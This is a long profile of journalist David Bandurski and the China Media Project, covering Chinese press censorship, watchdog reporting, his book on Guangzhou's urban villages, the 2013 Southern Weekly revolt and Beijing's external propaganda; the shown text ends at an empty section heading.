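# David Bandurski: journalist, author and director of the China Media Project

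## His career and the China Media Project

David Bandurski is an American journalist who has studied the Chinese news media, and the Chinese Communist Party's control of them, since 2004. He directs the China Media Project (CMP), an independent research group that follows journalism in China, the work of Chinese state media abroad, and the Party's specialised vocabulary. CMP's *About Us* page lists him as director, while ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, listed him as executive director in August 2024. The two titles appear to refer to the same job. He has also written a book of reportage about Chinese cities and co-edited one about Chinese investigative reporters, and CMP's recent work includes tests of Chinese chatbots. Most of this work describes how the Party controls information by choosing what people hear as well as by banning material.

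### The press he came to study

The Party supervises every news outlet in China. The state owns all print and broadcast media on the mainland, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' survey *Attacks on the Press 2007*, and central and local propaganda departments send editors frequent instructions and move them between posts. The highest of these departments, the Central Propaganda Department, controls virtually all of the country's newsrooms, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

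The instructions can control small details of how a story is presented without banning it. ChinaFile's *Censoring the News Before It Happens* (2013) gives examples of the kind of messages website editors receive. Editors might be told to report on the new provincial budget the next day but keep it off the front page and not compare it with earlier budgets, or to allow stories about a deputy mayor's embezzlement but leave out the comment boxes.

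By the early 2000s this system had stopped producing uniform newspapers. From the mid-1990s Chinese papers began to depend on advertising, sales and subscriptions, and Party newspapers set up commercial offshoots for city readers. These offshoots, known in Chinese as "child papers", got no state money, while the official "mother papers" kept their subsidies and mostly printed dry propaganda. In an interview with Frenkiel (2011), *Monitoring Changes in China's Media*, Bandurski explained that editors at the new papers still had to follow "propaganda discipline" but also had to consider their readers. Some reporters at the commercial papers came to believe that they worked for the public, and the new web portals could turn a provincial story into a national one overnight.

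Two stories in 2003 made the change obvious. Officials had tried to cover up the spread of SARS, a respiratory disease, and Sun Zhigang, a recent college graduate, had died after being beaten in custody in Guangzhou. Southern Metropolis Daily, a commercial paper, investigated Sun's death, and other outlets took up the story. Later that year the government repealed the national law under which police detained rural migrants in the cities and sent them home.

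### The founders, and Bandurski's arrival

Qian Gang and Yuen-ying Chan founded CMP, though Bandurski's long tenure makes it easy to mistake him for a founder. In 2003, Qian and Chan began discussing a project to work out how this sort of reporting could exist under such strict controls.

Qian worked as a journalist in China for 24 years, starting in the 1970s at the People's Liberation Army Daily, and wrote an award-winning book about the 1976 Tangshan earthquake. According to the Robert Bosch Academy's *Qian Gang* profile, he then helped create News Probe, a weekly investigative programme on state television, and served as managing editor of Southern Weekend, a Guangzhou newspaper known in his time for its independence. He came to the University of Hong Kong as a scholar-in-residence in autumn 2003.

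Chan had spent 23 years in New York, reporting for the New York Daily News, NBC News and Chinese-language papers. She moved to the university in 1998 and founded its Journalism and Media Studies Centre (JMSC). Eighteen years later, Chan recalled in *Keep up the good work* that she had expected to stay for two or three years.

The JMSC dates the start of CMP to late 2003, while CMP gives 2004. The two dates are probably compatible, since Qian was already in Hong Kong in autumn 2003 and the first visiting journalists came the following spring.

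Bandurski joined CMP in 2004, after a bachelor's degree at Indiana and a master's in journalism at Northwestern University's Medill School. For years his title at the university was research associate. He edited CMP's website and ran its English-language research, so many foreign readers came to know the project through him. By 2017 he was co-director with Qian and an adjunct lecturer at the JMSC. He later became CMP's sole director.

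### Fellowships and official phrases

One of CMP's two main activities in Hong Kong was Qian's fellowship programme, which over the years brought dozens of mainland journalists to the university for up to three months to write and teach. Bandurski told Roney that the visits allowed conversations that were impossible, or at least not easy, inside China (*Change and Control in China's Media*, 2014).

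The guests of 2004, whose profiles are on Bandurski's author page at CMP, show the kind of people the founders wanted to invite. Li Honggu was news editor of Lifeweek, a magazine that had infuriated censors with a feature on the military doctor who exposed the SARS cover-up. Liu Jianping of Southern Weekend had investigated the case of a farmer who attempted suicide on Tiananmen Square to protest local corruption. He wrote the story twice, but his editors killed it. Li Yonggang, a political scientist, had founded a popular scholarly website that the government forced to close in 2000. Pu Zhiqiang, a lawyer, had just won a libel case for the magazine China Reform, in which the court held that journalists should have immunity when a reasonably believable source backs up their story.

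These guests were also sources for CMP, which worked directly with mainland editors, writers and producers to document the formal and informal pressures on them. Much of this information is hard to get from published rules or from the newspapers themselves, because stories that editors kill never appear in print.

The project's second activity was reading the Party's publications closely. Official Chinese prose is formulaic, so a new slogan, or a change in the standing of an old one, can signal a change of policy. ChinaFile's *China Media Project* page collects some examples. Before the Party's 18th National Congress in 2012, CMP noted that the phrase "socialism with Chinese characteristics" was as strong as ever. When the congress opened that November, a CMP analyst read its political report. The analyst's preliminary conclusion, which has held up well, was that conservative forces remained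 very powerful and substantive political reform was unlikely.

In 2010 a group of former Party leaders sent an open letter to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, calling for freedom of speech and of the press. CMP, then based in Hong Kong, broke the news in English and posted a translation of the letter. According to JMSC's *Alumni* page, the BBC, The Guardian and The New York Times all linked to it, and the site had more visits than ever before.

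Qian summed up the period as the "Three C's" of control, change and chaos. Chaos gave some hope, because enterprising reporters could use the gaps in a confused system to go further than the rules formally allowed. When Bandurski lectured on this at Sciences Po in Paris, an audience member suggested that "confusion" might be a better third C, and he rather liked the idea. He and Qian gave the underlying account in a chapter of *Changing Media, Changing China* (Shirk, 2010), arguing that commerce, professional journalism and the internet had together changed the Chinese press.

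### The trade association that censored

Bandurski also did his own investigative reporting. In December 2007 the Far Eastern Economic Review published his article "Pulling the Strings of China's Internet", about the Beijing Association of Online Media. Yahoo!, Intel, Nokia, Ericsson and other technology companies had formed the association three years earlier, and it looked like an ordinary trade body that held social events. In 2006 it began "self-policing" the web, apparently to combat pornography. Bandurski (2007) concluded that it had become an active agent of the government's effort to stifle political discussion.

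Bandurski (2009) later described how he investigated the association. He spent weeks reading reports that had quietly appeared on its website, in which teams of "volunteers" listed violations at Beijing internet sites. The violations went well beyond indecency and included threats to social stability and breaches of the Four Basic Principles, the Party's core political commitments, which include its own leadership. When he asked a board member who was in charge of the association, he was sent to Chen Hua, a Beijing propaganda official. Chen ignored his calls for days, then emailed to say that he was very busy. The email listed both the city's internet administration bureau and the association under Chen's name.

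This evidence is simple and quite strong. The reports document what the volunteers were policing, and the signature shows that a government official was inside a supposedly private body. Neither establishes how much the foreign member companies knew.

The article almost certainly won him his 2007 Human Rights Press Award. Robert Bosch Academy's *David Bandurski* profile gives no title for the winning piece, but its description matches the article: an investigation of how China used professional associations to enforce internet censorship guidelines. Amnesty International's Hong Kong section, the Hong Kong Journalists Association and the city's Foreign Correspondents' Club jointly sponsor the awards. He had received a Merit Prize in Commentary in 2006, apparently from the same awards.

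### A narrower space

In January 2013, weeks after Xi Jinping took over the Party leadership, the authorities intervened at Qian's old newspaper, Southern Weekend. China Media Project's *A Tradition in Retreat* (2026) describes how they changed the paper's annual start-of-year message to readers, which the staff had drafted under the title "China Dream, Constitutional Dream". The authorities demanded deep revisions, which led to a vaguer title about dreams as a commitment to what ought to be. The Guangdong propaganda office then took the unprecedented step of editing the text itself, and the message was published as "We Are Closer to Our Dreams Than Ever Before". Journalists protested online, some joined a four-day strike, and crowds demonstrated outside the building. The chief editor took responsibility, the authorities suppressed the protests, and waves of new restrictions followed.

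When Roney asked the next year whether censorship might ease, Bandurski said he doubted it. He argued that the Party needed to control the media to maintain political stability, and that real change would require a press that served the public interest instead of the Party's.

He also thought that control damaged the people who exercised it. His favourite example was a 2011 protest in Dalian, when tens of thousands of people marched against a chemical plant. Social media carried millions of messages, photographs and videos, but the traditional media never covered the march. That night's national television news reported only that the plant project had been suspended, without giving a reason. The same bulletin launched a campaign against online "rumours" and announced a new income tax policy, which the tax authorities disowned a few days later as a forgery. The bulletin illustrates well his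 argument that people who have watched officials suppress true reports will stop believing official reports, even accurate ones, though one bad bulletin proves little about a national broadcaster.

Bandurski had several roles outside CMP in these years. He produced independent Chinese films through a Hong Kong company, Lantern Films. JMSC's *David Bandurski* profile describes this as past work. He sat on the executive committee of PEN Hong Kong, a bilingual society of writers that promotes free expression, and held a fellowship at the Robert Bosch Academy in Berlin, whose profile of him dates from 2017. Qian was in residence there that year. Bandurski also co-founded Decoding China, an online guide to what key terms in international relations and development cooperation mean in official Chinese usage. It uses CMP's close reading of Party language to help people who have to negotiate or sign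 documents with Chinese officials.

### From Hong Kong to the United States and Taipei

CMP later left the University of Hong Kong, sometime between November 2018, when it was still presenting talks there, and March 2025, when ChinaFile described it as based in the United States and Taiwan. CMP's own account of its history doesn't include the date or the reason.

Conditions in Hong Kong had changed. In 2011 Bandurski told Frenkiel that the city had far more freedom and a much stronger rule of law than the mainland. By 2016 Chan was writing that press freedom there was under challenge. In CMP's 2026 article on New Year's messages, a former reporter for the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao describes a system of self-censorship in which papers avoid much criticism of the government. These changes are a plausible background to the move, but they are not a documented cause.

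The group now works from the United States with a research hub in Taipei. Its staff page lists Bandurski, two managing editors and two researchers, plus a looser circle of contributors. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, supported the JMSC's research on Chinese media during the Hong Kong years. CMP's current page lists no funders.

The China Media Project (CMP) has turned its attention to two newer ventures. Lingua Sinica is an interactive map and biweekly newsletter about Chinese-language media around the world, from exile publications to the foreign operations of Chinese state outlets. CMP's *About Us* page for the site cautions that China can be influential in a country's media without being decisive, a point often missing from writing on this subject. Tian Jian, which CMP launched in 2024, is a Chinese-language magazine for and about journalists, with a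 training portal, the Tian Jian Field School, planned for 2026. It serves some of the same purpose as the old fellowships, but the journalists no longer have to travel to Hong Kong, and many of them no longer work in China.

Bandurski's recent writing has moved in the same direction. In *Supporting relevance*, a chapter in a Swedish anthology, Bandurski (2026) discusses China's media diplomacy, the hundreds of forums and training programmes through which Beijing promotes a model of media as instruments of state power. He argues that the best response is to support "service journalism", which earns a community's trust by reporting what it actually needs. In 2014 he used much the same reasoning to explain to Roney why Chinese readers deserted the Party newspapers in the 1990s. The commercial papers "offered relevance", he said, with local news, car sections and information about the property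 market.

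## Watchdog reporting and Dragons in Diamond Village

The commercial papers of the 1990s published exposés of crooked officials and companies alongside car sections and property news. The official Chinese term for such reporting is "supervision by public opinion" (yulun jiandu), which English writers often translate as "watchdog journalism". The Party endorsed it in the political report to its 13th National Congress in 1987, calling on the news media to support public criticism of errors in government work. In 1989 the Party defined it as the masses supervising the Party and the government through the news media, according to CECC's *Xinhua Editorial Emphasizes the Press Must Be Allowed to Supervise* (2004), a note by a US congressional commission on China.

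Bandurski (2007) explained in *Supervision by public opinion 舆论监督* that the phrase has two quite different meanings. Journalists who want an independent press use it as a safe substitute for "press freedom", a term that Chinese media mostly keep for attacks on the West. Officials use it to mean that media under Party control should uncover corruption and abuse of power, particularly in the lower ranks of the bureaucracy. In 1994 Jiang Zemin, then president, told a propaganda forum that supervision should help the Party and the government with their work and safeguard social stability.

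Unlike a free press, China's watchdog press can pursue only targets the Party finds acceptable, and the Party can change its mind after a story has run. The arrangement also suits the central leadership, because stories about a corrupt county official show that the leaders know and care about the problem. The Party's competing policy of public opinion guidance, which aims to steer what people think, has limited watchdog reporting since 1989.

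Newspapers had most to fear from the leaders of their own city or province, so editors got around some of the limits by sending reporters to investigate officials elsewhere, who had no power over them. In Uncovering Asia's *China*, a short history of investigative reporting, CMP's co-founder Yuen-ying Chan puts the high point in 2003, when state television honoured eight investigative journalists in an hour-long prime-time programme. The Party leadership banned cross-regional reporting in 2004, and from about 2005 it placed censors inside the more outspoken papers and magazines.

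### Eight cases

Bandurski edited *Investigative Journalism in China* (Hong Kong University Press, 2010) with Martin Hala, who had taught journalism in Prague and Bratislava. Most of its eight cases date from 1997 to 2003, and staff at the university checked and edited them while the reporters were in Hong Kong on fellowships. Reviewers disagree about who wrote the accounts. According to China Economic Review's *Speaking truth to power*, the journalists wrote all but one, Bandurski translated them and Hala added a discussion to each. Narramore (2012) describes the chapters as the editors' retelling and thinks this distances readers from the original reporting.

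The Beijing taxi case shows that official tolerance of investigative reporting had limits. Wang Keqin investigated the city's taxi industry and found corruption at the top and blatant exploitation of drivers. The China Economic Times ran the reports in a weekly supplement, which drew a large readership, and even a few top Party figures expressed dissatisfaction with the state of the taxis. According to Wong's (2012) review of the book, the supplement's staff then asked the government to let them publish more often and were asked in reply, "Who said you could do a report on Beijing's Taxi industry?" Wong mentions no reform of the industry. Wang became the most admired investigative reporter in China, but later left that work to campaign for labourers with black-lung disease.

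Lu Yuegang of China Youth Daily investigated a sulphuric acid attack on a peasant woman, Wu Fang, and found evidence implicating powerful local officials. One of the accused, Wang Baojiang, sued Lu and the paper for libel and won, and Wu Fang never got justice. In Henan province, Zhang Jicheng and other Chinese reporters documented the spread of HIV through the blood trade months before The New York Times did, but the central government acted only after the Times report appeared.

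The Party had already expelled Li Zhen, an official in Hebei province, for bribery before Lifeweek, a Beijing magazine, took an interest in his case. He was therefore no longer a "live tiger", the term Chinese reporters use for a corrupt official who still holds high office. Lifeweek pursued the story as its readership grew, and a court eventually sentenced Li to death. Wong gives some of the credit for the outcome to neican, internal reports through which editors pass stories too sensitive for the public to selected officials. The press added pressure to a case that the Party had opened, which roughly fits the official definition of supervision.

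According to Narramore, few of the eight cases ended in a just settlement or significant reform. He praises the book's understanding of Chinese journalism but regrets that it stops around 2003 and concentrates on print, when the internet was already changing journalism. The editors warn against a simple story of brave reporters against a repressive state, since some of the most adventurous reporting came from Party media such as China Youth Daily, which belongs to the Communist Youth League.

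### Villages inside the city

While editing other people's investigations, Bandurski had begun a long one of his own. Penguin published the result, *Dragons in Diamond Village*, in 2015. Melville House published the American edition in October 2016, subtitled *Tales of Resistance from Urbanizing China*.

The idea for *Dragons in Diamond Village* came from Ou Ning's documentary "Sanyuanli", about an urban village in Guangzhou. Lu Xinyu, a Shanghai professor and one of the early fellows in Hong Kong, had brought the film with her in a collection of independent documentaries. Bandurski recalled in HKFP's *Veteran China watcher David Bandurski on the back alleys of urbanising China* (2015) that he visited Sanyuanli within weeks. He spent the next ten years going back to places like it.

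An urban village is a former farming village that a growing city has surrounded. Urban villages exist because the state owns urban land in China, while village collectives own rural land, which is harder to develop. An expanding city usually takes the fields first, rezoning them parcel by parcel as state land, and leaves the houses alone. The villagers, now without farms, replace their one- or two-storey homes with blocks of four or five storeys and let rooms to migrant workers. The villagers call this "farming property". The blocks stand so close together that people call them "handshake buildings".

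In 2014 Guangzhou's 304 urban villages housed just under one million local villagers and roughly five million migrants, almost half of the city's population. Most migrants can't settle anywhere else, because factory dormitories have no room for families and the household registration system (hukou) ties people's schooling, healthcare and other benefits to their home town, however long they have lived in the city.

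### How Hebu lost its fields

Huang Minpeng, one of the book's main figures, is a farmer from Hebu, a village more than twelve miles north of central Guangzhou. He didn't finish primary school, so when he files legal petitions, he lays out the facts and others help him with the wording and typing. Bandurski tells Huang's story in detail in *The Chinese Dream*, an essay in Places Journal adapted from the book.

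In August 2009 the people of Hebu learned from the newspapers that a university had agreed to buy the use rights to their farmland. The deal supposedly settled their compensation too, though they had taken no part in the talks. Huang led daily marches. The city's chengguan, a force that handles evictions and clears street vendors, set up a headquarters in the village and cut power lines, wrecked sewage pipes and broke windows at the homes of families who spoke out. In late April 2010 five plainclothes officers took Huang away during breakfast, and the police gave him 20 days of administrative detention, a punishment that needs no trial. On 12 May, two days before his release, hundreds of police and chengguan surrounded the fields and bulldozed the crops.

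Bandurski found references to the same events in local government documents. Three days before the arrest, officials, police, planners and university representatives had met and agreed to break the stalemate with "a detailed plan and a fierce hand". The district later listed the events of 12 May as a case of unrest, cited "elements of instability", praised the township for its timely handling, and used Hebu as a case study. Bandurski thinks Huang's detention was almost certainly part of the plan. The timing makes this likely, though Huang's name does not appear in the passages he quotes. The district left the sewage pipes out of its list, so finding out about them meant going there and asking.

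According to Huang, the villagers received between 10,000 and 20,000 yuan each. Closer to the city, on the bus route to Hebu, a modest two-bedroom flat cost over two million yuan. Huang said he was less concerned about the price than about farmers having nothing left to live on once they had spent the money. When Bandurski visited, the new campus took up a small part of the land and the rest lay idle. Huang suspected that the university would resell the rights to developers, but Bandurski doesn't claim to have proved it.

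Huang went on protesting. In Resilience's *China's Urban Villages* (2019), Bandurski describes a journal in which Huang recorded his daily complaint calls to the city's hotline. Huang knew the calls were futile, but officials had to log and respond to each one.

### Xian Village

The central story takes place in Xian Village, in the middle of Guangzhou's business district, where the land is so valuable that people call it the "diamond village". The dragons are the villagers' racing boats. In 2009 the Dragon Boat Festival parade became a way to rally people against corrupt village leaders. Bandurski knew that a dragon on the cover of a book about China looks like a cliché, but in *On the Frontline of Urbanization with David Bandurski* (Holland, 2016) he defended it as an emblem the villagers had chosen.

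When Bandurski returned to the village around 2011 or 2012, a wall surrounded it and he expected it to disappear within six months, so he first set out to write its history. "No one wanted to talk about history," he says in China Economic Review's *Q&A*. People wanted to talk about corruption and land. Companies and government agencies almost never answered his questions, so he pieced together the land deals from company reports, court cases and news archives. He had carefully planned how to confront the village head, but then met him by chance on the street, asked him for directions and followed him as he inspected the demolition. In August 2012, Bandurski had a close call with local security thugs after slipping into the village at dusk.

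*The Siege of Xian Village* (Slate, 2015) confirms much of the setting. Its author, another reporter, lived in a tower overlooking the village. Lu Suigeng had run Xian as Party secretary since 1980 and, with a local official named Cao Jianliao, sold its land cheaply in return for kickbacks. Lu commissioned a village history with an appendix listing the collective's property, and from it the villagers discovered in late 2008 that they still owned 55 acres of village land and 22 acres of commercial land. Sit-ins began in August 2009.

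A year later hundreds of police arrived to clear the village market, and villagers fought them through the night with bamboo sticks. Slate reports 50 wounded on both sides. The district propaganda department's statement mentioned two injured demolition workers and three damaged excavators. Construction of the wall began in December 2011, and guards at its gates kept out the migrant tenants whose rent supported the village. Hundreds of families gave in and signed the redevelopment contracts.

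In 2013 investigators detained seven village officials and then Cao, who had risen to deputy mayor. The Guardian claimed in the headline of *Xian* (2014) that the village had taken on corruption "and won", which overstated the villagers' success. A judge ruled that the village officials could not face charges of public corruption because Xian had legally become a company. Lu's nephew got four years in jail and others got less, while Lu had fled abroad. In 2015 a couple of hundred families were still living among the rubble, divided over whether to work with the reformed village company. Lu was still missing in 2019, and Bandurski guessed that he was living under an alias on Australia's Gold Coast.

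Bandurski also tells several smaller stories around these two villages. According to the synopsis at Powell's, Lu Zhaohui, a Xian villager, refused to give up family land, and He Jieling, a housewife, wanted to open a hair salon, but her shop turned out to be in an unauthorised shopping centre. Another man, Li Qizhong, held out in a "nail house", the Chinese term for a home whose owner refuses to leave, and told Bandurski that violence was the only language officials understood. An interviewer asked in 2019 what had become of He Jieling, but Bandurski's reply covered only Lu Suigeng and Huang.

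### Who pays for the city

Bandurski argues that many city budgets depend on taking land cheaply from villagers and selling it to developers, so the officials who should protect the villagers profit from the sale. In *From Diamond Village to Wukan*, he told Wasserstrom that land sales had provided 40 percent of local government revenue in one part of Guangdong, a figure from the Financial Times in 2011. *Elite Capture and Corruption* (Ruan and Wang, 2022) found a similar alliance in two other villages, where cadres and rural elites used bribes, gifts and banquets to win over township officials.

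Migrants suffer as well. Cheap rooms in the urban villages help keep wages low, and the city avoids paying for housing and schools for its workers' families. Many parents leave their children in the countryside. When a city redevelops an urban village, Bandurski says, between thirty and sixty thousand tenants may have to move to another village further out, while investors buy the new flats. The official count of city dwellers goes up, but in his view many of these people have never really been allowed to settle.

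Office workers and taxi drivers in Guangzhou often told Bandurski that the people of Xian were all millionaires. He accepts that the villagers, as landlords, were better off than their tenants, but points out that village leaders could cheat them of their compensation and that police and hired thugs could terrorise anyone who asked about it. Kan's *Accumulation Without Dispossession?* raises a harder problem for his account. She studied a financial district on the edge of Guangzhou and found that governments increasingly obtain land by making village collectives partners in the rents, with less need for force. If she is right, the method used at Hebu may be an older one, even within the same city.

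Reviewers of *Dragons in Diamond Village* liked the reporting more than the structure and characterization. Watters (2016) found that the stories often read like a novel. The Publishers Weekly review praises the investigation of Xian's finances but calls the jumps between scandals "discombobulating" and the protagonists "noble ciphers". The Kirkus review credits Bandurski with a keen understanding of village life but finds the corruption hard to follow. The villains are thinly drawn, probably in part because villagers talked to Bandurski but officials mostly didn't, and companies and agencies left many of his questions unanswered.

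It is also hard to know how typical these villages are. Bandurski used to circle village names on a city map and visit as many as he could, and he almost always found trouble. That suggests the problem was common, but his visits were not a survey, and he chose his main stories because people in them fought back. Shipai, very close to Xian, was still untouched when he spoke to China Economic Review, and he thought officials were afraid of what would happen if they moved against it. He also left out most of his stories about migrants, so the book has much stronger evidence of what villagers lost than of what their tenants lost.

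The movement he described has since shrunk. Around 2011 and 2012, land protesters in different villages across south China were finding one another, partly through social media, but by 2019 he no longer saw this happening in the same way. Wukan, a Guangdong village that won the right to elect its own leaders after protests in 2011, shows the change. In 2016 the authorities jailed its elected leader for corruption, after a confession on state television that Bandurski believes they forced. Riot police arrested villagers who protested, and officials were far more aggressive towards foreign reporters than they had been five years earlier. Bandurski told Wasserstrom that during the crackdown all the information coming out of Wukan was from the local government and the police.

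## Public opinion guidance, from newspapers to AI-made propaganda

During the Wukan crackdown, officials harassed foreign reporters and put out their own account of events. The Party calls the policy behind both actions public opinion guidance (yulun daoxiang). It means steering what the public thinks by selecting, arranging and supplying information as well as banning it. Bandurski has written about this policy for most of his career.

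### After Tiananmen

The phrase comes from the Party's examination of the 1989 protests. On 6 May that year, with students demonstrating in Beijing, the Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, told propaganda officials that there was no big danger in making the news a bit more open. Newspapers and broadcasters in the capital began covering the students' demands constantly, and the movement spread. After the army crushed the protests on 4 June, the Party removed Zhao, and hardliners blamed his press policy for guiding matters "in the wrong direction". Bandurski writes that Zhao's successor, Jiang Zemin, officially introduced "guidance" that November. The story about Zhao comes from internal magazines of the Party, which had strong reasons to blame him, but it explains why Party leaders still treat a loosely controlled press as a threat to their rule.

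Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion*, an entry in CMP's dictionary of Party terms, breaks the policy into seven requirements. Major Party media must not contradict the Party in policy or spirit. The media should promote the Party's policies and help people understand them, and must bring public opinion into line where it differs from the Party's view. They must also stop unwelcome trends from spreading, reject news that is against the Party's interest, obey propaganda discipline, and train journalists in propaganda techniques.

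In ChinaFile's *Taming the Flood* (2015), Bandurski compares guidance to flood control, an image Party officials also use. In Chinese legend, Yu the Great tamed the floods by digging channels, after his predecessors had only built dams. A propaganda department working on the same principle keeps reporters away from a disaster, tells editors whose story to run, and fills the news with rescuers and visiting leaders. Its censors may have little to delete, because hardly anyone gets to write an unwelcome story.

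### Grabbing the megaphone

Guidance worked well enough for print and broadcasting, but by the late 2000s the Party was losing control of breaking news online. In June 2008, weeks after the Sichuan earthquake, President Hu Jintao visited the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, and announced a refinement called "channelling public opinion" (yulun yindao). Chinese journalists called it "grabbing the megaphone". The authorities would give only trusted sources, chiefly the Xinhua news agency and China Central Television (CCTV), access to the facts. They would then spread those sources' reports as widely as possible through web portals and commercial newspapers, which had won their readers by being unlike the Party papers.

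Party organisations also sent people into online discussions. In *China's Guerrilla War for the Web*, Bandurski (2008) described the paid commentators Chinese users nicknamed the "Fifty Cent Party". They pushed pro-Party views in chat rooms and forums and reported dangerous content to the authorities. He cited estimates that there were as many as 280,000 of them.

The first large empirical analysis of the operation came later, in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. Its authors worked out who the commentators were and what they posted, and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million comments a year. Most of these cheer for China or for the Party's revolutionary history, and they avoid arguing with critics or even mentioning controversial subjects. Bandurski had imagined something more combative, but the finding fits his general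 idea fairly well, since changing the subject steers a conversation without banning anything.

### Southern Weekly, January 2013

Bandurski has written several times about the revolt at Southern Weekly, which began with a change in how censors worked. For years the propaganda department had sent the paper orders in advance and punished editors afterwards. Nobody from the department read drafts, so editors could risk running a story. In May 2012 Tuo Zhen, a former vice president of Xinhua, became propaganda chief of Guangdong province and ended this arrangement.

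Qian Gang described the new rules in China Media Project's *Why Southern Weekly Said No* (2013), relying on Southern Weekly's in-house reviewer. Editors had to get each issue's theme approved before starting work. Once, the order to drop a report arrived after the newspaper had gone to press, and it had to destroy hundreds of thousands of copies. Insiders quoted in ChinaFile's *Media Censorship and Its Future* counted 1,034 articles that officials censored before publication in 2012.

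The New Year's greeting went through three versions, according to Chinese social media posts that Bandurski pieced together in the China Media Project's *A New Year's Greeting Gets the Axe in China* (2013). Dai Zhiyong wrote the first, in which he hoped that China's constitution would "cut its teeth" and that citizens could criticise the powerful loudly and confidently. Editors toned it down after Tuo objected. Officials kept the word "dream" but changed its meaning in the third version, which the paper printed. It had a vague passage about the constitution and a quotation from the People's Daily about how close the country was to its dream.

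They also added a front-page preface praising the Party. The editors had put Yu the Great on the cover to hint that leaders should let criticism flow, and the preface dated him to 2,000 years ago instead of 4,000.

Staff exposed the changes on their microblogs. Bandurski obtained a list of 98 people who had signed an open letter by the evening of 4 January, and a second list the next morning had 458 names. The signers included professors, lawyers, migrant workers and someone who signed as "a citizen seeking freedom". Managers then seized the paper's account on the microblogging service Weibo. According to China Media Project's *Inside the Southern Weekly Incident* (2013), the employee who ran the account held out for a while before giving up the login details, and a statement appeared two minutes later. The statement, translated in Heidelberg University's *Debates on the Nanfang Zhoumo Incident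 of January 2013*, apologised for the mistakes and claimed that the paper's own people had written both texts.

That provoked the strike. Freedom House's *The 'Southern Weekly' Controversy* (2013) dates it to 6–8 January, slightly shorter than the four days CMP later gave, and puts the crowd outside the building at up to 200. In Ningbo, 700 miles away, people photographed themselves holding placards in front of the local Party newspaper.

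Weibo blocked searches for the paper's name. The Central Propaganda Department blamed "external hostile forces". It ordered every news outlet to reprint an editorial from the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, that dismissed the protesters' demands as radical. The head of the Beijing News refused and offered to resign. Under threat of closure, his paper printed the editorial a day later, deep inside the issue. The web portals Sina and Sohu ran it with a disclaimer.

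Under the settlement, staff went back to work and stopped calling for Tuo's dismissal. In return, most of them would escape punishment, the chief editor would leave, and the intrusive checks before publication would end. Tuo kept his job. The next issue did not mention the dispute, and a week later the paper corrected errors that censors had introduced.

In *How the Southern Weekly Protests Moved the Bar on Press Control*, Bandurski (2013) argued that the newspaper's journalists wanted a return to older, looser censorship rather than an end to it, though some of the crowd wanted a free press. He called the settlement a "small victory" and thought it had taught propaganda officials that there were limits to control. A post on the Oxford Politics Blog instead took the quick deal as a sign that the system was still very resilient.

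The Oxford reading has proved more accurate, and Bandurski later took a similar view. By 2015 he was describing the incident as a low point from which professional journalism in China had not recovered. He and the media scholar Fang Kecheng wrote the introduction to *Silencing Chinese Media* (2020), in which Guan, a former reporter at the paper, recounts the revolt. They report that Southern Weekly is now generally seen as mediocre and increasingly irrelevant. None of the journalists in the book still worked there, and many of the 2013 staff had gone into public relations for internet companies. Bandurski and Fang acknowledge that politics was only part of the cause. Chinese newspapers' advertising revenue had also been falling by more than 30 percent a year since 2014.

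### The floodgates hold

Later in 2013 the authorities targeted the "Big Vs", Weibo users with verified accounts and huge followings. They detained and publicly humiliated one of the best known, the investor Charles Xue. China's highest court ruled that users could face prosecution for a "harmful" post if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 shared it. Bandurski considers this crackdown as important as the defeat at Southern Weekly, because public anger online had often made it safer for newspapers to report a story.

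The duty to follow guidance, which the Party had once placed on editors, also spread to more people. In February 2016 Xi Jinping said that guidance covered advertising, entertainment and newspaper supplements as well as news. The following year the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, required users of chat groups, including those on WeChat, to "adhere to correct guidance".

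Bandurski's most detailed example of the tighter system is the Oriental Star, a cruise ship that capsized on the Yangtze on the night of 1 June 2015. Twelve of the more than 450 people aboard survived. Within 12 hours, the Central Propaganda Department told the media to recall their reporters and use only reports from Xinhua and CCTV.

He found 1,410 articles from the first seven days in a news database, but most of the stories on the busiest day came from the official outlets Xinhua, CCTV and China News Service. Commercial papers in Chengdu, Beijing and Guangzhou filled their front pages with the same Xinhua photograph. Tianjin had 43 residents on the ship, but its commercial tabloid gave most of its front page to the opening of the summer barbecue stalls. Counting deleted articles would miss nearly all of this control.

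A few papers along the Yangtze did slightly more. Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, for example, asked a maritime expert why the ship had sent no distress signal. Four years earlier, after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, commercial newspapers had covered the disaster boldly for a week, and many outlets had ignored their instructions.

### Telling China's story abroad

External propaganda, which officials call "international communication", is the effort to shape how foreigners see China. In his chapter on media aid for the Swedish EBA anthology, Bandurski traces its recent growth to a grievance among Party leaders, who believe that Western media dominate the global conversation and that China lacks "discourse power" (huayuquan). In Xi's version of history, Mao Zedong ended foreign aggression and Deng Xiaoping ended poverty, but China still suffers from being scolded. Xi told the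 Politburo in May 2021 that China needed favourable opinion abroad for stability at home.

Central outlets such as Xinhua once did most of this work. Chongqing piloted the first international communication centre in 2018, and provinces and cities have set up others since 2021, bringing the total to more than 100 by the end of 2024. The centres answer to local propaganda offices and use the staff and equipment of local media groups. In August 2025 Yunnan's centre ran a five-day seminar for journalists and influencers from China and six South-East Asian countries, with classes on video production and AI and tours about China's good works in the region. CMP's database records at least 133 forums, tours and cooperation agreements around the world in the 22 months to October 2025.

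These figures measure effort, and Bandurski concedes that the effects are notoriously hard to measure. His evidence on persuasion is thin. He cites a 2019 study by Brazys and Dukalskis, who found that news reports about China were more favourable in places near an active Confucius Institute, one of the language and culture centres that China sponsors abroad. He contrasts this with a 2024 analysis by Nantulya, who found mixed results in Africa and quoted a Kenyan journalist as saying that if a fellowship in Beijing was meant to influence their work, it had failed, though people are poor judges of whether something has influenced them. Neither work tested the communication centres, and the tone of a local news report doesn't show what its readers believe. Bandurski's view that personal contact makes official narratives more persuasive is plausible, but the chapter doesn't prove it.

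He is more convincing about what is wrong with Western media aid. Donors give only about 0.5 percent of their development assistance to media and information, and at most 8 percent of that goes directly to media organisations in the recipient countries. He also thinks donors have rewarded hardship and heroism over usefulness, leaving outlets that depend on grants and have few readers. He prefers service journalism, such as a Spanish-language health newsletter on WhatsApp and fridge magnets with a Texas Tribune voter guide. These examples suggest that useful outlets can build an audience, but they do not show that Chinese state media would find that audience harder to win over.

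### Scripts, presenters and videos

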